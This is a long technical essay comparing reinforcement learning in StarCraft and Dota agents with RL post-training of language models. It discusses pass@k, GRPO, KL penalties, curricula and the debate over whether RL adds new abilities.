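Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI appears to have released the weights of its finished agent, so only the companies could look for plans inside AlphaStar Final or the network that beat OG. Even they could not observe what either network would do if it could change its own reward, because the designers fixed the rewards and the networks had no access to anything outside the games.

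DI-star, SenseTime's StarCraft agent, is the most promising substitute. Its developers published their code and a trained agent that plays Zerg against Zerg. Anyone with enough computing power could train probes on the agent's memory, compare them with probes that see only the current observations, and alter the signals they find to see whether the agent plays differently.

If DI-star's network accepts a human strategy as an input, as AlphaStar's did, researchers could also test what it does when following that strategy conflicts with winning. They could give it a slow build order that is bound to lose against an early attack, then send the attack. An agent that had learned to value following the strategy should keep to it longer than one that had learned to value winning. They could then repeat the test with attacks unlike those in its training, where a learned response to a familiar rush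 would help less. The result would apply to DI-star, and only by analogy to AlphaStar, which had a different training run and different opponents.

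## Do the same lessons hold for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Developers train language models in a similar order to AlphaStar. In pretraining, a network learns to predict human text piece by piece, much as AlphaStar learned to predict human actions. Developers then improve the resulting base model by reinforcement learning, often after fine-tuning it on selected examples. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a program that checks the answer or runs the code.

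| Game agents | Language models |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human replays | Pretraining on human text |
| KL penalty towards the supervised agent | KL penalty towards a reference model, usually the one that reinforcement learning started from |
| Shaped reward | Partial credit, such as the share of tests that a piece of code passes |
| Choice of opponents | Choice of problems |

The comparison is loose, partly because a base model has a far broader prior than AlphaStar's supervised agent, which had learned a single game. The base model may already know several ways to solve a problem, but it also has more abilities that could get worse when training concentrates on one kind of task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's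 score rose while the other's fell. Developers of language models also often combine rewards from many tasks, whereas AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were each trained to win one game.

Most language-model training also has no opponent. In Dota 2, self-play gives even a weak agent some wins to learn from, but a mathematics problem does not get easier for a weak model. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and weights each answer by

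(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every answer to a problem fails, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will fail all 16 attempts in a typical group 85 per cent of the time.

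The choice of problems therefore plays part of the role that matchmaking played for AlphaStar. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) dropped problems their model always solved or always failed. This is a cruder version of the league's x(1 − x) weighting, which favoured even matches.

### Measuring new abilities with pass@k

In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or mostly makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They relied on pass@k, the share of problems for which a model gives at least one correct answer in k attempts.

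Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them in 10 per cent of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves one problem in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) has risen from 10 to 45 per cent. But if a problem counts as solved when any of 20 attempts succeeds, the base model averages 88 per cent and the trained model 50. The base model scores higher whenever each problem gets seven or more attempts.

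To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This is the chance that k answers drawn from the sample include a correct one.

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 mathematics problems that it did not train on.

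| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23. Some correct answers could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the problems solved least often and found at least one sound solution to most of them. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. But a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts tested.

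Pass@k may understate the practical gain from reinforcement learning. A correct answer that appears once in 200 attempts is of little use unless something can pick it out, so making it appear nearly every time is a large improvement.

AlphaStar looks very different on the same measure. Under Blizzard's rating model, the supervised agent would have less than a 2 per cent chance of winning even one of 1,024 games against a player as strong as AlphaStar Final. Reinforcement learning therefore took AlphaStar well beyond what repeated sampling from the supervised agent would have produced. AlphaStar trained for 44 days, which raises the question of whether language models would gain new abilities with longer training.

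### Longer training and help at the start

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning in one study, ProRL, extended what a model could solve on a type of puzzle at which its base model did poorly.

In a similar effort at NVIDIA, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They reported gains of 14.7 per cent on mathematics, 13.9 per cent on programming and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. But the original model had failed many easy puzzles because it put its answers in the wrong format. Liu and colleagues also measured average scores, not pass@k, so their results do not show whether the trained model could solve problems that the original could not.

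Sun and colleagues tested this by inventing a programming language for a factory puzzle, so that no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. Their 4-billion-parameter base model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts. Training it with a pass/fail reward achieved nothing, because it had no successes to learn from.

They then rewarded the model for the share of tests that each program passed. The model stopped improving after about 100 steps and still almost never wrote a fully correct program. At that point they switched to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1 per cent of problems, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

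The partial credit worked like OpenAI Five's shaped reward, but the programming model could not learn at all without it, whereas Dota 2 agents could learn slowly without shaping. Sun and colleagues also removed the partial credit once it was no longer needed, while OpenAI Five's shaped reward stayed in place throughout training.

Demonstrations can provide the same kind of start. Cai and colleagues used pass@256 to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, then trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them before returning to reinforcement learning. They did this three times with each of five models. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. StarCraft Commander's developers also needed human examples to teach their agents the reaper rush.

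A model may also have every skill a problem needs but be unable to combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small models on artificial tasks made up of simple operations. Some of the models could carry out every operation reliably, but reinforcement learning did not help them because they never produced a complete solution. Reinforcement learning helped a great deal after they were given a few examples of complete solutions. The Banshee raid described earlier poses the same difficulty.

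Training a language model on separate skills is a poor substitute for training it on tasks that combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on single operations barely improved performance on long chains of them, while training on the chains improved performance on both the chains and the single operations.

### Results from late 2026

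More recent experiments show that reinforcement learning can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves. Cheng and colleagues most often saw the 2025 pattern, in which pass@1 rises and pass@1024 falls, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. On another test, adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change.

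The same team compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training, using 16 answers to each question from before and 16 from after. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16. Some of those methods were probably rare in the base model rather than absent, since a method it used 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44 per cent of the time.

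*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) compared 14 pairs of base and finished models on three benchmarks that require a model to use tools over many steps. Internet text contains few examples of such tasks, and the base models were given a simple program that helped them call the tools. On an online shopping benchmark, the base version of Gemma-4-31B succeeded at least once in 128 attempts on over 85 per cent of tasks, compared with 56 per cent for the finished version. However, the finished version solved 26 per cent of the tasks on every attempt, while the base version solved none that consistently.

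In 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the base model gained more from extra attempts than its post-trained version did. The post-trained versions had gone through several kinds of training, and their developers have not fully disclosed the details, so Oh and colleagues cannot attribute the whole effect to reinforcement learning.

The 2026 results therefore contradict the general claim that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. When the base model already solves most problems occasionally, training tends to make its answers more reliable and less varied. When successes are rare at first, training can add abilities if partial credit, demonstrations or practice on related problems produce enough successes to learn from. These experiments used models with at most about 35 billion parameters, so the balance between these two effects may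 differ in the largest commercial systems.

### Staying close to the starting model

AlphaStar was trained with an explicit penalty to keep it near human play. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning can keep a language model fairly close to its starting point without such a penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some copies learned by imitating correct answers, and others learned from a pass/fail reward with no KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the two groups were equally good at the new task, the copies trained on reward had kept more of their other skills.

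The likely reason is that a model trained on reward learns from its own answers. Suppose a network is shown a picture of a 4 and must indicate whether the digit is even or odd, with any even digit counting as a correct answer. At first it answers "2" with a probability of 30 per cent, "4" with 10 per cent and "3" with 60 per cent. The closest policy that is always right never answers "3" and keeps the other two answers in proportion, with "2" at 75 per cent and "4" at 25 per cent. Its KL divergence from the original is 0.92. Imitating a teacher who always answers "4" would also give perfect results, but with a divergence of 2.30.

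In an experiment on digits like these, divergence from the original network accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the networks forgot. In the language models, it accounted for 71 per cent. Imitating labels chosen to lie as close as possible to the original network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so forgetting depended on how far the network moved, whichever method was used.

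Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, for pass/fail rewards and under certain conditions, policy-gradient learning ends at the closest fully successful policy. Cheng and colleagues later qualified this with a model in which training without any KL penalty leaves only the correct methods that the base model used most. In the same model, even a tiny penalty preserves the base model's relative preferences among the methods that remain.

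Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that good answers can disappear even with a penalty. Suppose a language model gives the best answer (reward 1) 10 per cent of the time, a decent answer (0.9) 70 per cent and a useless one (0) 20 per cent, for an average reward of 0.73. In their simplified model, each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to e^score. With a learning rate of 1, each update changes an answer's score by its probability times its reward minus the average, or p × (reward − 0.73) in the first update. The best answer's score rises by 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.027, and the decent one's by 0.7 × 0.17 = 0.119. After one update, the average reward rises to 0.76, but the probability of the best answer falls to 9.7 per cent.

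They prove that this can continue until the best answer is so rare that learning almost stops. A KL penalty weak enough to let the model improve takes effect too late to prevent this. Yue and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments, where adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

Huang and colleagues propose repeatedly replacing the reference model with the latest version of the policy. Each stage can then use a strong penalty without tying the model to its original behaviour. Liu and colleagues had already done this in their long training run, after progress stalled or scores suddenly fell. TStarBot-X used an earlier version of the same idea, penalising the agent for diverging from a recent copy of itself.

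AlphaStar kept a fixed reference for 44 days and still improved greatly, possibly because of the direction of its KL penalty. The 2026 theorem concerns KL(π‖base), which allows an answer to become extremely rare. AlphaStar may have used the opposite direction, KL(base‖π), which keeps the probability of every human option above a minimum.

In games, the natural tendency to stay near the starting policy does not seem to have been enough without a KL penalty. AlphaStar's ablation agent already started from weights trained on human games and learned from its own games, but adding the penalty still made it much stronger. Diplomacy agents trained without one drifted away from human conventions. In a game, the best reply changes whenever the opponents do, so a policy can keep moving away from where it began, whereas a mathematics problem has the same correct answers throughout training.

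### Should experience outgrow human data?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton credit human data with producing today's general-purpose models, but expect future agents to gain superhuman abilities mainly by acting and observing the results. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, what AI can extract from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, 2025). They think experience has no such limit, because an agent produces better data as it gets stronger. They predict that data from experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems" (quoted in TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025).

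A reply on a personal blog, *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), agrees that static datasets describe the past and that agents should learn throughout their lives, but objects to treating reward as the whole of experience. Yue and colleagues, who cite the essay, argue that a language model needs human data to begin learning, because it can write so many different texts that it would almost never earn a reward if it started from scratch. The same data then limits its search, because most answers unlike anything in the data are nonsense and training discourages them. Yue and colleagues suggest that agents which act repeatedly in an environment, as Silver and Sutton propose, might escape this limit.

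Silver and Sutton could cite OpenAI Five, which reached a professional level without imitating human games. AlphaZero is a purer example, because OpenAI Five depended on a hand-written reward and item lists. Silver and Sutton's critics could cite AlphaStar, which stayed below the level of the Very Easy bot when it was trained without human data in an ablation.

AlphaStar also supports part of Silver and Sutton's case. Although it depended on human data more than OpenAI Five did, its training in 2019 already included far more experience than human data. At ten minutes each, its 971,000 human replays come to about 18 years of StarCraft, while each of the league's 12 learning agents played for 200 years.
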